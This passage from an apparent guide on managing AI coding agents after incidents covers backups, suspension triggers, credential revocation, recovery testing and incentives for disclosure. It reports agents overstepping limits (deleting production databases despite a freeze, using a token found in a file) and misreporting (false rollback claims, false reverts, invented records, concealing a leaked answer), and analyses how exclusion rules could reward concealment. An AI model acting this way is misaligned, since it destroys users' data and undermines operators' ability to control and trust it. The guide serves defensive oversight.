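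The backups in the guide's example may not be isolated enough from the agent. The example creates a bucket in the same project, gives a scheduled job the keys, and suggests adding a step that deletes old dumps. An agent with full access to the project could probably read those keys and delete the newer dumps too. The guide also allows storage outside Railway, which is safer if the agent has no credential for it. With an upload-only key, even the job that makes the dumps couldn't destroy them.

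With such a copy, the operator can safely ignore an agent's claim that every version is gone. At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month, keeping fourteen daily dumps of 20 gigabytes each would cost 14 × 20 × $0.015 = $4.20 a month, before network charges. But the copy would lack anything added since the last dump, and the operator would have another copy of the customers' data to protect.

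### Three reasons to suspend an agent

An operator could suspend an agent after it does something destructive, gives an account that doesn't match the record, or admits to damage. The table shows when each trigger could have applied in five known cases.

| Case | Destructive act | Mismatch | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | At the deletion | When the rollback worked | When Lemkin asked |
| PocketOS | At the request to delete the volume | None known | When Crane asked |
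| False revert in issue #8549 | None; a ban on edits could have applied | When the developer checked the file | None reported |
| False deployment in r4587 | None | When somebody compared the versions | After the user's challenge |
| Personal website, July 2026 | When Prisma reset the tables | None reported | Within minutes, before anyone asked |

A destructive act is the best trigger for exclusion because it doesn't depend on anything the agent says, but it is hard to recognise. A rule matching the word "delete" would catch the PocketOS request but miss `npm run db:push`, the wrong address that led Prisma to reset a live database, and the setting that Railway's agent changed. A monitor for sudden drops in the number of rows would be more likely to catch these, but only after the loss, and the whole PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The operator should therefore block the acts that a rule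 can name and use the monitor to stop whatever the agent does next. A planned clean-up would also set off the monitor, so somebody has to approve it in advance.

A mismatch shows that the operator doesn't know the state of the system, even if nothing is broken yet. In issue #8549, the developer could reasonably have stopped the agent from editing or pushing anything until the settings file was restored. But FaithDetector's results imply more than one flag per report, so suspending an agent at every mismatch would stop it constantly. Only false statements about shared systems should trigger a suspension, and the agent can usually keep read access while someone checks.

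An admission takes no effort to collect and may arrive before any alarm, as it did for the owner of the personal website. It may also be incomplete. The PocketOS agent's long answer, for example, left out the token. An admission is therefore a good reason to pause the agent's writes and check the record, but it doesn't reliably indicate what the operator will find there.

Whatever triggers the suspension, the operator should suspend the agent by disabling its credentials or permissions. A message telling the agent to stop is no better than a freeze declared in a prompt.

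### What to withdraw

An agent can leave behind access and unfinished work that outlast its session. After an incident, an operator needs to deal with:

- credentials the agent used or could read, including tokens it found for itself. Deleting the file that held a token isn't enough, because the agent may have copied it, so the operator has to cancel the token with the provider;
- tokens that belong to no particular person. Railway's *Access groups* describes a way to limit which projects people can reach, but workspace tokens still reach every project in the workspace. Railway advises treating them as equivalent to administrator access and reviewing them separately;
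- SSH keys, which give access to a server's command line. The release that introduced undoable deletions also introduced keys that belong to a whole workspace and sessions that survive a lost connection, and cancelling an API token may not affect either;
- connections to outside services. On Railway, each connector belongs to the person who created it, so several people may have to remove their own;
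- running jobs and sub-agents, which are other agents that the first one started. A scheduled job may hold its own credential, and Railway's API can give tasks to agents in the cloud, which may keep working after the original session ends;
- pending deletions. The 48-hour countdown presumably continues after the operator revokes the token that started it, so somebody has to cancel the deletion itself;
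- saved notes that carry a false status forward, such as the wrong task count in `STATE.md`.

Replit's checkpoints complicate the last item because each one stores the agent's memory and conversation along with the project's files. Going back to a checkpoint from before the agent wrote a false note removes the note, but going back to a later one restores it. An operator who doesn't know when the agent wrote the note should correct it by hand and include the evidence beside the correction.

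Cancelling a credential breaks every other program that uses it, which tempts people to put it off. If the agent has its own credentials from the start, the operator can cancel them without taking down other programs, such as a payment service. The provider's log will also show more clearly which requests came from the agent.

### Testing the recovery

An agent should never test a rollback alone. The Replit agent falsely claimed that no version of the database survived, and an agent could also make the opposite mistake by reporting a successful restoration without looking at the restored data. An agent can draft the commands, but a person or the platform should run the test and inspect the result.

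On Railway, such a test can be fairly safe. According to Railway's list of releases, point-in-time recovery for Postgres arrived on May 15, 2026, three weeks after the PocketOS deletion. It builds a new database beside the old one, which keeps running. The operator can compare the two, then switch the application over or copy back the missing rows. But a user has to enable the feature beforehand, because it can't restore the database to a time before its first backup.

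Restoring a production database on Replit can cause a second loss of data if the user mistypes the time. By default, users can restore the database to any second in the past seven days, though they can shorten this window to six hours or turn it off. The restored version replaces the live one, and the user can then go further back but not forward. Exporting the current database first is worth the delay, even if the database is damaged.

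Replit's agent has been able to consult the company's documentation since August 2025. That should make a false statement like the one Lemkin received less likely, but it doesn't replace testing a rollback. One current documentation page says that rolling back to a checkpoint restores the development database along with the files. Another says that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option. An agent could quote either page accurately and still be wrong about what a rollback will do. Replit's AI tools also write the checkpoint descriptions, so a user should choose a checkpoint by its time and contents, not its description.

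The provider's automated support can be wrong too. The Railway bot told denseflux that backups were available on the cheaper Hobby plan, and said that Postgres backups required the Pro plan only after denseflux posted a screenshot. It also said that Railway doesn't restore data after actions by users, including those its agent takes for them. Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, as PocketOS learned, but a customer evidently can't count on getting one.

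The dashboard isn't conclusive either, as the PocketOS case showed. If it shows no backups after a serious loss, the operator should ask the provider's staff to check for them before rebuilding anything.

Rehearsing a restoration before any incident makes all this easier. Railway writes, "A backup you have never restored is unverified." In its guide, the user restores a dump into a scratch database, compares the size of each table with production, and checks some recent rows. The user then records how long the restoration took and how old the dump was, which shows how long an outage might last and how much work would be lost.

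The suggested command reports Postgres's estimated row counts, so important tables need an exact count. Counting wouldn't expose invented records, though. A database of 4,000 fictional people would pass if all 4,000 came back, so somebody should also compare a few rows with an outside source, such as payment records.

### When to restore access

An apology or explanation from the agent isn't enough to restore its access. The operator should first show from the record which command and credential caused the damage. Someone should then try the same command on a copy of the system, using the agent's new credentials, and confirm that the system refuses it. On Railway, that means checking the response for errors as well as reading the status code.

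Testing the agent's behaviour takes much longer. If an agent causes damage in a fraction *p* of similar situations, the chance of seeing no damage in *n* independent tests is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the failure rate *p* is 1 percent, the chance of passing *n* = 300 tests without a failure is about 5 percent. An operator would therefore need about 300 clean tests to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 percent, and even a 1 percent rate is too high for a production database. Permissions are a better basis for restoring access than good behaviour because a single refused command can show that one route is closed.

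SaaStr recommends that agents start with few permissions and earn more by proving reliable. This works only while the agent stays the same. A new model, tool or set of instructions can change how it behaves, so the old version's good record may be weak evidence that the new one is reliable.

The same problem arises when an operator excludes one session and the same model returns in the next. Ending a session removes its conversation, which can help if the agent had misunderstood the system or if an angry exchange had started to influence its answers. But the next session usually has the same tools and credentials, so if the cause was a token in a readable file, the new session can find it too. Saved memory can also bring the misunderstanding back.

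Excluding a session makes sense only if the cause lay in that session. In most cases, the exclusion should apply to a credential or a kind of task, for any model that might do the work. If Claude had been replaced with another company's model but the PocketOS token had been left in place, the new model could have used the token in the same way.

### Whether exclusion discourages disclosure

Excluding agents for admitting damage might teach them not to report it. People report fewer mistakes at work when they expect punishment, though a coding agent doesn't have a job to lose.

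The threat of losing access could still lead a model to hide damage. If its instructions say that it will lose access after causing damage, an admission would stop it from finishing its task, so a model trained heavily to finish tasks might leave the damage out. Training could have a similar effect over a longer period. If a developer treats every suspension as a bad outcome when training the next model, a session in which the agent reported its damage would score worse than one in which nobody noticed. The model would then learn from the penalty without remembering any suspension.

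The people who use agents also respond to the rule. An agent usually reports first to the developer running it. If passing on the agent's admission means their team loses the agent for a week, the developer has a reason to fix the table quietly.

Ignoring admissions would still be reckless, because an operator who lets an agent continue after it reports a deleted database disregards the earliest warning available. There is also no direct evidence that exclusion makes coding agents disclose less. In Ghosh's tests, the models named their cheats when he asked for a report, which suggests that they often disclose readily, but no production access was at stake in those puzzles. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview used a leaked answer without saying so, which shows that some models do withhold such information, though nobody has linked this to a fear of exclusion.

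The design of the rule matters more than whether it includes exclusion. Suppose an agent loses access for *E* days if it reports damage and *C* days if it conceals the damage and the record reveals it, which happens with probability *d*. A system that tried to minimise its exclusion would do better to report the damage only if:

*E* < *d* × *C*

If both exclusions last two days and the record reveals half of all concealed damage, an agent that conceals damage is excluded for one day on average and an agent that discloses it is excluded for two, so the rule rewards silence. The operator can reverse this by making the exclusion for concealment longer than four days. Detecting more of the damage isn't enough while the two exclusions are equally long, because even if the record revealed all of it, agents would be excluded for two days either way. A rule that excludes only agents that admit damage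 sets *C* to zero and always rewards silence.

Agents probably don't calculate like this, but training and developers' choices can push them in the same direction. On balance, an operator should suspend an agent after an admission but base any longer exclusion on the damage shown in the record. Prompt and accurate disclosure should shorten that exclusion, but the agent should get credit only for what the record confirms. Otherwise, a model could earn a shorter exclusion with a long, dramatic confession that leaves out the token. Asking the agent what it changed is also wiser than threatening it in the prompt.

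### The Replit case with these measures in place

The table replays Lemkin's case with an enforced freeze, Replit's current separation of databases, monitoring, an outside backup and a tested recovery.

| What happened in July 2025 | What would happen with the measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent supplied fictional people and, by Lemkin's account, false test results | It could still write to the development database and to the conversation | Little |
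| Lemkin ordered a freeze and the agent kept making changes | The agent would have no write access during the freeze | Prevented |
| The agent deleted the database | The freeze would block the command; without it, the command would reach only the development database | Prevented, or limited to test data |
| Lemkin learned of the deletion by questioning the agent | A monitor would report the missing rows and suspend the agent | Earlier discovery |
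| The agent said that rollback didn't cover databases | It could consult Replit's documentation | Less likely, but possible |
| The agent said that it had destroyed all versions | Lemkin would have a copy that the agent couldn't reach | Harmless if believed for an hour |
| Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked | He would save the conversation, export the database and restore it to the minute before the deletion | Less risk of further loss |
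| Lemkin went back to using the agent | It would return with access to development only | Safer |

The entry for the deletion depends on whether Lemkin had published his app, which nobody has made public. Replit now creates the production database when a user publishes an app. If Lemkin hadn't yet published his, his business contacts would have been in the development database, where today's agent can still delete data. Separating the two databases would then not have protected the contacts, and only the freeze would have stopped the command. Lemkin would also have needed the checkpoint rollback and, if the button works that way, would have had to select its database option.

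The freeze would also have been inconvenient, because Lemkin was still building the app through the agent and would have had to lift the freeze whenever he wanted a change. If he had lifted it on the evening of July 17 for a last improvement, separate databases would have been the next protection, and if they failed, a monitor would have had to catch the deletion.

None of these arrangements would have stopped the agent from inventing people, because it needed permission to write test data and used that permission to make them up. Lemkin could have discovered that they were fictional by looking up a few of the names.
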